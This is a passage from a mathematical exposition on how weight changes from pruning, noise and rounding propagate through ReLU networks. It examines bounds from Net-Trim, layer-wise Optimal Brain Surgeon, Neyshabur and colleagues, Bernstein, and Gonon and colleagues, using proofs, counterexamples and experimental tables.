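The first inequality holds for every matrix because squaring the sum of the absolute entries gives the sum of the squared entries plus nonnegative cross terms. The second holds because the original matrix W_l meets both conditions exactly, and the solution Ŵ_l has the smallest sum of absolute entries among all matrices that meet them.

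Scaling the Frobenius norm of every W_l to 1 would not be enough, because Net-Trim can increase the Frobenius norm. For example, if a neuron has weights (0.5, 0.5) and all its training inputs are multiples of (1.1, 1), a single weight of about 0.955 on the first input gives the same outputs. This change reduces the sum of the absolute weights from 1 to 0.955 but increases the Frobenius norm from 0.707 to 0.955.

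### Returning to the original units

Let s_l be the sum of the absolute entries of W_l before scaling. Scaling divides the activations of layer l by s_1 s_2 ⋯ s_l, because every matrix up to that layer shrinks. A tolerance of τ_l in the scaled network therefore corresponds to a tolerance of t_l = s_1 ⋯ s_l τ_l in the original one. Multiplying both sides of the theorem by s_1 ⋯ s_L gives

‖Ĥ_L − H_L‖_F ≤ s_2 s_3 ⋯ s_L t_1 + s_3 ⋯ s_L t_2 + ⋯ + s_L t_(L-1) + t_L,

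where H_L and Ĥ_L are now the outputs in the original units. The product is back, and its factors are sums of absolute entries, which are at least as large as Frobenius norms. For a 100-by-100 matrix whose entries all have the same magnitude, the sum is 100 times the Frobenius norm. In the worked example of the previous section, the two layers after the first have absolute sums of 3 and 3. This gives an amplification factor of 9 for an error in the first layer, compared with 3.54 for Frobenius norms and 3.16 for spectral norms.

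The follow-up paper *Fast Convex Pruning of Deep Neural Networks* (Aghasi, Abdi and Romberg, 2018) describes the scaling as involving "no loss in generality". This is true of the theorem, which converts to any other scaling, but the tolerances change. In a deep network, the scaled output can be so small that a seemingly strict tolerance allows it to change completely. In practice, Aghasi and colleagues skip the scaling and set each tolerance to a fixed fraction of the norm of the layer's activations. The bound with the products applies to this procedure.

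### The cascade version

In the cascade version of Net-Trim, each layer receives the activations of the layers already pruned. With this input, the original W_l may not meet the two conditions, and there may be no matrix that does. Aghasi and colleagues therefore relax both. For neurons that were on, the new tolerance is √γ_l times the error on those neurons when the unpruned W_l is applied to the pruned input, where γ_l ≥ 1 is a constant they call the inflation rate. A neuron that was off may turn on, but its pre-activation may not exceed the one that W_l would give with the same input.

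Under these conditions, the error after layer l is at most √γ_l ‖W_l‖_F times the error after layer l−1. In the scaled network the Frobenius norms are at most 1, and the second theorem of the paper follows:

‖Ĥ_L − H_L‖_F ≤ τ_1 √(γ_2 γ_3 ⋯ γ_L).

For ten layers with an inflation rate of 1.1, the bound is about 1.54 τ_1. The 2018 paper defines the inflation rate without the square root, so its bound is τ_1 γ_2 ⋯ γ_L. For ten layers with a rate of 1.01, this bound is below 1.1 τ_1.

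The cascade bound has one term instead of L terms because every later tolerance is proportional to the inherited error. If pruning the first layer caused no error, the tolerances of all later layers would be zero. In the original units, the bound is t_1 times the product of √γ_l ‖W_l‖_F over all later layers, so it also contains a product of Frobenius norms. These norms are of the original matrices, so one can compute their product before pruning.

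In one experiment, Aghasi and colleagues applied the cascade version to a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons that separates points on two spirals. They set the first tolerance to 1 percent of the norm of the first layer's activations and the inflation rate to 1.1, then tightened the last layer's tolerance by a further factor of 0.35. This reduced the number of nonzero weights between the hidden layers from 39,770 to 2,663, and the output changed by 4.6 percent of its norm. They did not compare this change with the bound.

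### Layer-wise Optimal Brain Surgeon

Optimal Brain Surgeon is a pruning method from 1993 that uses second derivatives of a network's training error to find the weights whose removal increases that error the least. It needs the inverse of a matrix with one row and one column for every weight, which is impractical to compute for a network with over a hundred million weights. Dong and colleagues apply the same idea to one layer at a time and replace the training error with the change in that layer's output.

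They define the layer error as a root mean square over the n training samples:

δ_l = ‖H̃_l − H_l‖_F / √n.

Dividing by √n makes the error comparable between training sets of different sizes. But the error on one sample can be large even when the average is small. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, δ_l = 1 could mean an error of 245 on one image and none on the others. Neither this bound nor Net-Trim's applies to inputs outside the training set.

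To choose the weights, Dong and colleagues look at the change in the pre-activations. Its root mean square is at least δ_l, because the rectifier never lengthens an error. With the layer's input fixed, the mean squared change is an exact quadratic function of the weight change, so a second-order formula involves no approximation. Let C be the average of hhᵀ over the training samples, where h is the layer's input. If the incoming weights of one neuron change by a vector u, the mean squared change in its pre-activation is uᵀCu. Deleting weight q means that u_q = −w_q, while the neuron's other weights are free to adjust. The smallest possible mean squared change is

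w_q² / (C⁻¹)_qq.

The factor 1/(C⁻¹)_qq is the mean square of the part of input q that no weighted sum of the other inputs can reproduce. Removing a large weight can therefore cause little error if its input is nearly redundant and the other weights are adjusted to compensate. For example, if a neuron has weights 0.3 and 0.2 on two inputs that are always equal, deleting the smaller weight reduces the pre-activation by 40 percent, but raising the other weight to 0.5 removes this error.

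Dong and colleagues' score has an extra factor of 1/2, which would be correct if they used the true second-derivative matrix. They instead compute C, which is half that matrix, so their scores are half the actual squared error and their error estimates are about 71 percent of the correct value. The method still removes weights in the same order, but an error threshold based on the scores is less strict than it appears.

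### The proof, step by step

Let Δ_l = ‖Ĥ_l − H_l‖_F / √n be the accumulated error after layer l, again as a root mean square. After the first layer, Δ_1 = δ_1, because both networks receive the same input. The next step of the proof goes from layer l to layer l+1.

Let w be the row of pruned weights for neuron i of layer l+1, and let h and ĥ be the original and accumulated activations of layer l for training sample j. By the subadditivity of the rectifier, applied in both directions as before, replacing h with ĥ changes the pruned neuron's output by at most |w·(h − ĥ)|.

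By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most ‖w‖ ‖h − ĥ‖. Now square it and add over all neurons and all samples. The squared lengths of the rows add up to ‖Ŵ_(l+1)‖_F², and the squared lengths of the errors add up to ‖H_l − Ĥ_l‖_F². Taking the square root and dividing by √n gives

‖Ĥ_(l+1) − H̃_(l+1)‖_F / √n ≤ ‖Ŵ_(l+1)‖_F Δ_l.

This limits the inherited part of the error. The rest is the layer error δ_(l+1), and by the triangle inequality

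Δ_(l+1) ≤ ‖Ŵ_(l+1)‖_F Δ_l + δ_(l+1).

By induction, this recursion unrolls in the same way as the general one, and for L layers

Δ_L ≤ Σ_k ‖Ŵ_L‖_F ⋯ ‖Ŵ_(k+1)‖_F δ_k,

where k runs from 1 to L and the product is 1 when k = L. The published theorem has the root-mean-square change in the pre-activations in place of δ_k, which makes it slightly weaker.

The bound uses the norms of the pruned matrices, so one can evaluate it only after pruning. These norms are often smaller than the original ones, but they can be larger because the method adjusts the weights it keeps. In the example with two equal inputs, the norm of the neuron's weights rises from 0.36 to 0.5.

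Most of the slack in the bound comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which is exact for a neuron only if the error h − ĥ is parallel to that neuron's weights. The proof applies the inequality to every neuron in the layer, so this step is exact only if the same error is parallel to every row of the weight matrix. If the rows are perpendicular, an error can be parallel to at most one of them.

### Ten identity layers

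In a network of ten layers with 100 neurons each, where every weight matrix is the identity, each layer passes an input with no negative entries on unchanged. If we change only the first layer, its activations are still nonnegative because they come out of a rectifier, so the nine later layers pass them on unchanged. The output error therefore equals the layer error of the first layer.

Each identity matrix has Frobenius norm √100 = 10, so the bound multiplies the error by 10⁹ over the nine later layers. Net-Trim uses sums of absolute entries instead, so each factor is 100 and the product is 10¹⁸. Net-Trim's first theorem requires scaling the network, which removes this factor from the bound but does not make the bound tighter relative to the output. Each scaled layer divides its input by 100, so the output is 10⁻²⁰ times the original input, and the tolerance τ must be even smaller for the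 bound of 10τ to restrict the output at all.

Pruning the other layers too makes the bound slightly looser. If we delete the top-left weight in all ten matrices, the first deletion sets the first activation to zero and the other nine have no further effect, so the output error is the first entry of the input. But the bound uses layer errors calculated from the inputs each layer received before pruning, so all ten are equally large, and each pruned matrix has Frobenius norm √99. The bound is then about 1.06 billion times the actual error. Dong and colleagues say their theorem shows that the accumulated error "will not explode". Their upper bound can't show this because it grows by a factor of about ten per layer, although it doesn't show that the error explodes either.

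The identity matrix is one extreme, and rank-one matrices are the other, since their Frobenius and spectral norms are equal. If every layer has rank one, the two products of norms are also equal, so using the Frobenius norm does not loosen the bound.

The bound can even be exact for such layers. Suppose every entry of a 100-by-100 matrix is 0.01, so that both norms are 1. An error with 100 equal positive entries passes through nine such layers unchanged, exactly matching the bound. An error in a single neuron shrinks to a tenth of its length in the next layer and then keeps that length, so the bound is ten times too large, however many layers follow.

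Using Frobenius norms can loosen the bound for nine layers of width 100 by a factor of anywhere from 1 to 10⁹, depending on where the matrices lie between these extremes. Untrained networks are closer to the 10⁹ end. A common initialisation for ReLU networks draws each weight at random with variance 2 divided by the number of inputs, which keeps the lengths of both the activations and small errors roughly constant from layer to layer. At width 100, such a layer has a Frobenius norm of about 14, and the product over nine layers is about 2 × 10¹⁰.

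### The argument from relative error

Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the product of norms can be quite large. Their answer is that the output grows by the same product, so the error stays small relative to the output. Write P for the product of the norms of layers 2 to L. They estimate the size of the output as

‖H_L‖_F ≈ P ‖H_1‖_F.

If only the first layer has an error, the bound on the output error is P δ_1. Dividing by the estimated output cancels P, and the relative output error becomes

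δ_1 / (‖H_1‖_F / √n),

which is the relative error of the first layer. The formula in the paper has 1/n where it should have 1/√n, because δ_1 is a root mean square and the norm in the denominator has to be one too. The mistake is also in the version that Dong and colleagues published at the NIPS conference later in 2017. For 60,000 training images it makes the relative error 245 times too large, so correcting it would help their case.

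A more serious problem is that the layer norms give only an upper limit on the size of the output, and the actual output can be much smaller. Dividing an upper limit on the error by an upper limit on the output doesn't give an upper limit on their ratio. In the identity network, P is 10⁹ but the output is exactly as large as the first layer's activations, so the bound on the relative output error is 10⁹ times the relative error of the first layer.

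The actual relative error in that network does stay the same from layer to layer, so the conclusion is correct for that network even though the argument for it is not. In other networks the conclusion is also wrong. Suppose the first layer's activations are (1, 0.9) and the next layer computes their difference, with weights (1, −1). An error of 0.1 in the first activation is 7 percent of the length of (1, 0.9), but it changes the next layer's output from 0.1 to 0.2, an error of 100 percent. The relative error grows because the subtraction nearly cancels the activations but leaves the error at 0.1. The choice of norm doesn't cause this failure, because the layer's weight matrix has rank one and its Frobenius and spectral norms are therefore equal.

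A valid bound on the relative error requires a limit on how much more the later layers can stretch an error than they stretch the activations. Baykal and colleagues' condition numbers, from the previous section, are limits of this kind.

### Which layers to prune least

In the sum of Dong and colleagues, the first layer's error is multiplied by the most factors, so if the norms are above 1, the sum gives errors in early layers the most weight. That is not a safe reason to prune those layers least. In the identity network, an error of a given size has the same effect on the output whichever layer it arises in, but the bound is a billion times larger for an error in the first layer than for one in the last.

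The same question has come up for large language models. *Determining Layer-wise Sparsity for Large Language Models Through a Theoretical Perspective* (2025) argues that errors from early layers accumulate into a "reconstruction error explosion" and recommends removing fewer weights from those layers. One of its theorems shows that pruning a layer more heavily raises a lower bound on the next layer's error. The actual error can stay the same when its lower bound rises, so the theorem alone doesn't show that the error grows. *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity* (2026) reports that, in experiments disturbing one layer at a time, later layers absorbed part of the disturbance. Language models have components that plain ReLU networks lack, so neither result applies directly to those networks.

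In their smallest network, Dong and colleagues pruned the earlier layers more heavily, although their bound seems to imply they should do the opposite. They kept 6.7 percent of the weights in the first layer, 20 percent in the second and 65 percent in the last. The first layer held 235,000 of the network's 266,000 weights, so most of the weights that could be removed were there.

### The pruning experiments of 2017

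That network was LeNet-300-100, which classifies MNIST digits with two hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons. Before pruning, it misclassified 1.76 percent of the test images. Dong and colleagues reported in May 2017 that their method kept 7 percent of the weights and had an error rate of 3.10 percent before any retraining. Magnitude pruning, which deletes the weights with the smallest absolute values, kept 8 percent of the weights and had an error rate of 81.32 percent, compared with about 90 percent for random guessing.

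The gap was also large in bigger networks. Before pruning, AlexNet, an image classifier with a thousand classes, left the right class out of its top five guesses for 20.08 percent of images. With 11 percent of the weights left, this rate was 26.87 percent for the layer-wise method and 57.68 percent for magnitude pruning.

These results make magnitude pruning look worse than it is in practice, because people normally retrain the network afterward. The magnitude-pruned LeNet-300-100 had an error rate of 1.95 percent after 140,000 training steps, while the other network reached 1.82 percent after only 510. A reviewer of the Net-Trim paper by Aghasi and colleagues, which used a similar comparison, called magnitude pruning without retraining a particularly weak baseline. The reviewer pointed out that setting many weights to zero makes the pre-activations vary less, so negative biases tend to switch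 neurons off.

The experiment is good evidence for the way Dong and colleagues choose weights to delete and adjust the remaining ones, but it isn't evidence that their theorem is tight. The proof doesn't depend on how the weights are chosen, so the same inequality holds for the magnitude-pruned network and for one with randomly deleted weights, which had an error rate of 85.72 percent. Dong and colleagues didn't compute the right-hand side of the inequality for any of these networks, and the 3.10 percent would be the same however much that side exceeded the output error.

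Another difference is that the theorem limits the average change in the output, while the experiment counts wrong answers. Dong and colleagues note in an appendix that the output error doesn't translate directly into accuracy. One reviewer of their paper considered the bound "good to know" but "not very useful", and another objected that the theory doesn't cover the classification error of the whole network.

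A smaller experiment in the same paper shows how loose the connection is. Dong and colleagues pruned only the middle layer of LeNet-300-100, once with Net-Trim and once with their own method, at several settings. The relative layer error in the table is the change in the layer's output divided by the size of that output.

| Method | Weights kept in the layer | Relative layer error | Misclassified images |
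|---|---|---|---|
| Net-Trim | 19% | 0.13 | 13.24% |
| Net-Trim | 7.4% | 0.62 | 28.45% |
| Net-Trim | 4.2% | 0.71 | 47.69% |
| Layer-wise Optimal Brain Surgeon | 7.4% | 0.37 | 4.56% |
| Layer-wise Optimal Brain Surgeon | 3.8% | 0.71 | 10.83% |
| Layer-wise Optimal Brain Surgeon | 3.4% | 0.70 | 11.34% |

Only one layer changes here, so errors don't accumulate, and the last layer is the same in every case. Two networks with the same layer error therefore have the same bound on their output error. But of two networks with a relative layer error of 0.71, one misclassifies 47.69 percent of the images and the other 10.83 percent. A layer error of 0.70 from the layer-wise method even leads to fewer mistakes than an error of 0.13 from Net-Trim. The direction of the error, which a norm-based bound ignores, evidently matters at least as much as its size.

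A change in a network's output can improve its accuracy. Aghasi and colleagues trained a digit classifier on only 1,000 images and then pruned it with Net-Trim. Its accuracy rose from 89.2 to 89.8 percent on test images and from 39.2 to 52.9 percent on images with 10 percent random noise. A bound on the output error does not distinguish these changes from harmful ones of the same size.

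## Spectral norms, relative weight changes and the role of depth

For ten identity layers of width 100, a bound with Frobenius norms can exceed the actual error by a factor of a billion. Spectral norms avoid this because the spectral norm of an identity matrix is 1 at any width. In 2017 Neyshabur and colleagues used spectral norms to condense the layer-by-layer argument into one formula. In this formula, ‖W‖ is the spectral norm of a matrix W, r_l = ‖U_l‖/‖W_l‖ is the relative perturbation of layer l, and P = ‖W_1‖ ‖W_2‖ ⋯ ‖W_L‖ is the product of the norms of all layers.

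### The perturbation lemma

The formula, Lemma 2 of their paper, applies to a ReLU network with L layers and no biases. If r_l is at most 1/L in every layer, then for every input x

‖ẑ_L − z_L‖ ≤ e · ‖x‖ · P · (r_1 + r_2 + ⋯ + r_L),

where e is about 2.718. The factor ‖x‖ · P is an upper limit on the length of the original output, and the sum adds up the relative changes. The constant e allows for the way changes in different layers compound.

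The proof is an induction on the layers. Let E_l = ‖ẑ_l − z_l‖ be the error in the pre-activations of layer l, P_l the product of the first l norms, and S_l the sum of the first l relative perturbations. The claim is that

E_l ≤ (1 + 1/L)^l · ‖x‖ · P_l · S_l.

At the input, where l = 0, both sides are zero. For the next layer, the recursion from the split with Uh gives

E_(l+1) ≤ (‖W_(l+1)‖ + ‖U_(l+1)‖) E_l + ‖U_(l+1)‖ ‖x‖ P_l.

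This is the only place where the proof uses the 1/L condition, which implies that ‖W_(l+1)‖ + ‖U_(l+1)‖ is at most (1 + 1/L) ‖W_(l+1)‖. Substituting the claim for E_l, and writing ‖U_(l+1)‖ as r_(l+1) ‖W_(l+1)‖, gives

E_(l+1) ≤ ‖x‖ P_(l+1) · [(1 + 1/L)^(l+1) S_l + r_(l+1)].

Multiplying r_(l+1) by (1 + 1/L)^(l+1) can only increase the right-hand side, and it turns the bracket into (1 + 1/L)^(l+1) S_(l+1), which gives the claim for layer l+1. After the last layer, the extra factor is (1 + 1/L)^L, which is at most e because 1 + t ≤ e^t for every t. This factor is about 2.59 for ten layers and 2.70 for a hundred.

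The proof gives a looser bound than it could, because it treats every layer as if it had changed by the full 1/L and then inflates each new term by an unnecessary factor. For changes much smaller than 1/L, the right constant is close to 1.

The lemma fails for networks with biases, because when the input is zero, the right-hand side is zero but the error may not be. The lemma applies again if each layer's biases are added to its weight matrix as an extra column and a 1 is appended to the layer's input. Each enlarged matrix then needs an extra row that passes this 1 to the next layer, so its norm is at least 1.

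### A sharper form without the condition

Keeping the actual value of 1 + r_l in each layer leads to a smaller bound and makes the condition unnecessary. Let Q_l = (1 + r_1)(1 + r_2) ⋯ (1 + r_l), and suppose that E_l ≤ ‖x‖ P_l (Q_l − 1). The same recursion gives

E_(l+1) ≤ ‖x‖ P_(l+1) · [(1 + r_(l+1))(Q_l − 1) + r_(l+1)] = ‖x‖ P_(l+1) (Q_(l+1) − 1).

The supposition is true at the input, where both sides are zero, so for the whole network

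‖ẑ_L − z_L‖ ≤ ‖x‖ · P · [(1 + r_1)(1 + r_2) ⋯ (1 + r_L) − 1].

This bound holds for weight changes of any size. If a single layer changes by 45 percent, for example, the bound is 0.45 ‖x‖ P at any depth.

Identity layers attain the bound. Let every W_l be the identity I, let U_l = εI with ε positive, and let the input x have no negative entries. Each changed layer multiplies its input by 1 + ε, so the output changes from x to (1 + ε)^L x. The error is ((1 + ε)^L − 1) ‖x‖, which equals the bound. *Approximation speed of quantized vs. unquantized ReLU neural networks and beyond* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2022) uses the same example with W_l = λ_l I to prove that a closely related layer-by-layer inequality is optimal. Equality still holds if the scale and the relative change differ from layer to layer, as with the one-neuron layers considered earlier.

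Under the lemma's own condition, the sharper form also lowers the constant from e to e − 1, or about 1.72. Let s be the sum of the relative perturbations. Since 1 + r_l ≤ e^(r_l), the bracket is at most e^s − 1. If every r_l is at most 1/L, then s is at most 1. The curve e^s − 1 bends upward and passes through 0 at s = 0 and through e − 1 at s = 1, so between these points it lies below the straight line (e − 1)s. This gives

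‖ẑ_L − z_L‖ ≤ (e − 1) · ‖x‖ · P · (r_1 + r_2 + ⋯ + r_L).

The argument works as long as the sum is at most 1, so one layer may change by more than 1/L if others change by less. No constant below e − 1 works at every depth. With identity layers and ε = 1/L, the sum is 1 and the error is ((1 + 1/L)^L − 1) ‖x‖, which approaches (e − 1) ‖x‖ as L grows.

### Linear networks and the first-order estimate

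The product formula also appears in Bernstein's doctoral thesis, *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2023). Bernstein wanted to know how far one training step can move the weights without damaging the network, and proved the formula for deep linear networks, which have no rectifiers. The same bound holds with rectifiers because they never increase the size of an error.

For linear networks, Bernstein also bounds the difference between the output error and its first-order estimate. The length of this difference is at most

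‖x‖ · P · [(1 + r_1) ⋯ (1 + r_L) − 1 − (r_1 + ⋯ + r_L)].

With two layers the bracket is r_1 r_2, because the estimate omits only the term U_2 U_1 x.

This second inequality does not carry over to ReLU networks. In the three-layer worked example, raising the top-left weight of W_1 by 1 raised the output by 3. The first-order estimate is 2, because it is computed as if the first neuron of layer 2 stayed off. The bracket is zero because only one layer changed, but the estimate is wrong by 1.

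For smooth activation functions, second derivatives can be used to bound the missing part. *Bounds on Deep Neural Network Partial Derivatives with Respect to Parameters* (Patil, Fallin and colleagues, 2025) does this for control systems that adjust a network's weights while they run. Its bound is the squared length of the weight change times a quadratic polynomial in the length of the input. The result covers smooth alternatives to ReLU such as Swish, but not ReLU, which has no second derivative at zero.

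Their formula for the second derivatives also mistakenly keeps the norm of a weight matrix that differentiation removes. For the function w_2 tanh(w_1 x), the second derivative with respect to w_1 and w_2 is x when both weights are zero, but the formula gives an upper bound of zero. The mistake does no harm if one replaces every norm with a common upper bound of at least 1.

### The two effects of depth

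If ten layers of norm 1 each change by 1 percent, the first-order sum is 10 percent, the sharper bound is 1.01^10 − 1, or 10.5 percent, and the original lemma's bound is 27 percent. All three are percentages of ‖x‖ · P, the largest output that the norms allow. The actual output can be much smaller, as in the worked example, where ‖x‖ · P is 10.6 and the output is 3.

The table extends this to deeper networks and larger norms, assuming an input of length 1 and a 1 percent change in every layer. The last three columns use the sharper form.

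| Layers | First-order sum, norms 1 | Original lemma, norms 1 | Norms 1 | Norms 1.1 | Norms 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.105 | 0.27 | 107 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 1.36 | 0.64 | 76 | 7 × 10¹⁴ |
| 100 | 1.00 | 2.72 | 1.70 | 23,000 | 2 × 10³⁰ |

When the norms are 1, depth affects the bound only by adding layers that can change. The bound grows almost in proportion to the number of layers while s, the sum of the relative changes, is small, and it never exceeds e^s − 1. Bernstein concludes that the change per layer should shrink as 1/L. If each of the L layers changes by η/L, the bracket stays below e^η − 1 at any depth. For a fixed total change, an even split gives the largest bound, but the difference is modest. A total of 1 gives a bound of 1 if a single layer changes and at most 1.72 if the change is spread over many.

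Bernstein tested the 1/L rule by training ReLU networks of various depths and widths on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. With the factor 1/L in the step size, the training loss depended on η in much the same way at every depth. Without it, the best η decreased as the networks got deeper. This supports the scaling with depth but does not test whether the bound is close to the actual change in the output.

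The product P has a much stronger effect. Ten layers of norm 2 multiply the bound by 1,024. Neyshabur and colleagues point out that the bound can avoid exponential growth if the spectral norms are close to 1. Deeper networks need norms closer to 1. If every norm is 1 + c/L, P is at most e^c. With a hundred layers, P is about 2.7 if every norm is 1.01, but almost 14,000 if every norm is 1.1.

Spectral norms below 1 shrink both the bound and the output. Ten layers of norm 0.5 reduce every input to less than a thousandth of its length. Gonon and colleagues therefore regard norms of at least 1 as the reasonable case. They add that a computer's number format probably limits how large the product of the norms can usefully be. If the product may not exceed 1,000, for instance, each layer in a hundred-layer network with equal norms can have a norm of at most 1.07.

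A large product of spectral norms doesn't always mean a large relative error. If all ten layers are 2I and each changes by 1 percent, the error and the output both grow by a factor of 1,024, so the relative error remains 10.5 percent. The relative error can still grow when activations nearly cancel, as in the previous section's example.

### Random and worst-case changes

The spectral norm of a weight change is hard to infer from the sizes of its individual entries. The Gaussian noise used earlier to model rounding, with standard deviation σ in a layer of d inputs and d outputs, has a Frobenius norm of about σd. Its spectral norm is only about 2σ√d, because no single direction contains more than a small part of the noise. For d = 1,000 and σ = 0.001, the two norms are about 1.0 and 0.063.

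Adding 0.001 to every weight instead gives a matrix of rank one, with both norms equal to 1.0. The entries are about as large as before, but they all push the same way. The difference compounds over ten identity layers when the input has length 1 and equal positive entries:

| Change in every layer | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm | Sharper bound | Output error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.001 | 1.0 | 0.063 | 0.85 | about 0.10 |
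| 0.001 added to every weight | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1,023 | 1,023 |

In the second row, each layer doubles its input, so the output grows to 1,024 times its original length and the bound is exact. An attacker who can choose the signs of tiny weight changes could cause this growth. If the bound used the Frobenius norm of the changes instead of the spectral norm, it would also be about 1,023 for random noise.

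For random noise, even the spectral-norm bound is eight times too large. The bound allows for the worst direction in every layer, where U_l multiplies a vector's length by 0.063, but U_l multiplies a typical vector's length by about σ√d, or 0.032. The bound also allows for perfect alignment between the errors from different layers. With random noise, these errors point in unrelated directions, so their squared lengths add instead of their lengths. Ten such errors together have a length of √10 × 0.032, or 0.10.

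The result depends on the estimate used for the spectral norm. Neyshabur and colleagues use a limit with an extra logarithm, which for these ten layers is 0.146 instead of 0.063. This exceeds 1/L = 0.1, so their lemma would not apply, and the sharper form would give 2.9. *The role of invariance in spectral complexity-based generalization bounds* (Pitas, Loukas and colleagues, 2019) removes the logarithm from the main term. For a layer with s nonzero weights in every row and column, its limit is of order 2σ√s.

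They also treat convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position of an image. For q-by-q filters with a input channels and b output channels, the spectral norm of the noise is at most about σq(√a + √b), plus a small logarithmic term, which is the only part that depends on the image size. With 3-by-3 filters and 64 channels on each side, the bound is roughly 50σ. On a 32-by-32 image, the Frobenius norm of the same noise is about 6,000σ, because the full matrix has some 38 million nonzero entries. In simulations with one-dimensional layers, the average spectral norm closely followed the formula.

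Weight changes from training are closer to the worst case than to noise. For a single training example, the gradient of each layer has rank one, so its spectral and Frobenius norms are equal. Bernstein assumes that this remains roughly true for many examples, and that all singular values of a weight matrix are about equal. Under these assumptions, in a layer of width 1,000, a gradient step with 1 percent of the weight matrix's Frobenius norm has about 32 percent of its spectral norm. Bernstein gives an intuitive argument for the first assumption but doesn't prove it.

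Random matrices also show how loose P still is. The nine untrained layers of width 100 whose Frobenius norms had a product of 2 × 10¹⁰ have spectral norms of about 2.8 each, with a product of about 12,000. Even that is far above the typical case, in which a small error hardly grows as it passes through the network. A closer estimate requires measuring how the layers act together, for example through the derivatives of the actual network, instead of multiplying their norms.

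### From weight noise to a generalization bound

Neyshabur and colleagues needed the lemma to bound a classifier's error rate on new data. They first add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the trained weights. They choose σ so that, with probability at least 1/2, every class score changes by less than γ/4 for every input of length at most B. The margin is a difference of two scores, so it changes by less than γ/2. They use the lemma and the limit on the noise's spectral norm to work out how large σ can be.

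The next ingredient is the PAC-Bayes theorem, which concerns a random choice of network. It bounds the average error rate of the noisy networks on new data by their average error rate on the training data plus a penalty. The penalty grows with the distance between the distribution of noisy weights and a distribution fixed before training, here Gaussian noise centred at zero. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which in this case equals

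(‖W_1‖_F² + ⋯ + ‖W_L‖_F²) / (2σ²).

Frobenius norms appear again here because the penalty depends on how far training has moved the weights from zero, and that distance is a sum over all entries. A larger noise level σ makes the penalty smaller but may change the output by more than the margin allows, so the best σ is the largest the lemma permits.

Because the noise leaves the margins largely intact, the result also applies to the network without noise. For m training examples and layers of width d, its error rate on new data exceeds the share of training examples with a margin of at most γ by an amount of order

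(B · P / γ) · L · √( d · ln(Ld) · Σ_l (‖W_l‖_F² / ‖W_l‖²) / m ),

apart from a small term for the confidence level. Only spectral norms multiply across layers. The Frobenius norms appear in a sum of ratios, each between 1 and d.

The formula rarely gives a useful numerical bound. In a network of ten orthogonal layers of width 1,000, which has ten million weights, each ratio is 1,000. Even if B · P / γ is 1 and we ignore the logarithm and the unstated constant, the bound on the error rate falls below 100 percent only with more than a billion training examples. Neyshabur and colleagues show that their result improves on older parameter-counting bounds only if the ratios are well below d/L, which is 100 here. They also acknowledge that another group soon published a strictly better bound.

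Pitas and colleagues used their estimates of the noise to reduce the factor that depends on the architecture. For the image classifier VGG-16, it fell from about 10,000 to about 300, before division by √m. These figures assume that the norms contribute a factor of about 1. They report that with the norms of trained networks, the bounds are still several orders of magnitude too large to constrain the error rate.

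Researchers still use the form of this argument. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) bounds the error rate of a classifier's worst class when an attacker can move each input by up to ε. The bound depends on the weights through the same product and the same sum of ratios, with B + ε in place of B. The training method derived from the bound acts on a different term, the matrix that records which classes the network confuses.

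### Bounds from the size of the entries

If we know only that no weight exceeds B in magnitude, the product also depends on the width d. The parameter-by-parameter bound of Petersen and Zech, (2Bd)^H · p · δ for H hidden layers and p parameters, contains a factor of Bd for every hidden layer. Each pre-activation is a sum of up to d terms, so a layer can multiply the largest entry of its input by Bd. The bias can add another B, which is covered by doubling the factor to 2Bd.

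The power of d looks like an artefact of the proof, but it isn't. Let all weights be B, all biases 0 and all inputs 1. Each layer then multiplies its input by exactly Bd. Lowering every weight by a small δ changes each output by about

(H + 1) · d · (Bd)^H · δ.

For nine hidden layers of width 1,000 and B = 1, this is 10³¹ δ. Petersen and Zech's formula gives 5 × 10³⁶ δ, about 500,000 times as much. However, no valid formula that uses only B and the widths can give less than 10³¹ δ.

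Knowing the spectral norms can make the bound much smaller. Changing every weight by up to δ gives each U_l a norm of at most 1,000δ, and an input with entries between −1 and 1 has length at most √1,000. If all ten layers have spectral norm 1, the sharper bound for small δ is about 10 × 1,000 × √1,000 × δ, or roughly 320,000δ.

### What no worst-case bound can avoid

Gonon and colleagues combine limits on the norms with changes measured entry by entry. They consider all networks of depth L and width at most d in which every weight matrix has norm at most r and every bias vector has length at most r, with r at least 1. For two such networks whose parameters differ by at most δ, they prove that the outputs differ by at most

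c · d · L² · r^(L−1) · δ,

where c depends on the set of inputs and on how one measures the outputs, but not on the depth or the widths of the hidden layers. They also construct pairs of networks whose outputs differ by almost c′ · L · r^(L−1) · δ, for another constant c′. The pairs consist of scaled identity layers, as in the example that attains the sharper bound.

Any bound that holds for every network in this class must therefore grow at least as fast as L · r^(L−1), so the exponential factor is unavoidable when r is above 1.

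Gonon and colleagues leave open whether the extra factor of dL in their upper bound can be reduced. A small example shows that the width d must remain in the bound. Let the first layer spread one positive input x evenly over d neurons with weights r/√d, let all weights in the middle layers be r/d, and let the last layer sum the activations with weights r/√d. Every layer then has norm r. Lowering all the middle weights by δ lowers the norm of each middle layer by dδ and the output by about (L − 2) · d · r^(L−1) · δ · x.

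The second factor of L comes from the biases. If r = 1, biases of length 1 can make the activations in this example grow in proportion to the depth. The change in the output is then about dL²δ/2, so the upper bound has the right order. For a fixed r above 1, the contributions of the biases form a geometric series, and the bound needs only one factor of L.

Because of this exponential growth, deeper networks need finer rounding. Gonon and colleagues round every weight down to a grid of spacing η and ask how fine the grid must be to keep the output error below a fixed tolerance for every network in the class. Suppose the first layer multiplies its input by slightly less than η and every later layer multiplies it by r. Rounding sets the first layer to zero, which makes the output zero and produces an error of nearly η · r^(L−1) · ‖x‖. The spacing must therefore shrink as 1/r^(L−1), and the number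 of bits per weight must grow in proportion to the depth. With r = 2, each additional layer requires one more bit per weight.

That requirement depends on the tolerance being fixed in absolute terms. Outputs in this class can be as large as r^L · ‖x‖, so a fixed tolerance is a smaller share of the possible range as the depth increases. If the tolerance is a fixed share of r^L, the same example no longer requires the spacing to shrink with depth.

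## How rescaling the neurons changes the bounds

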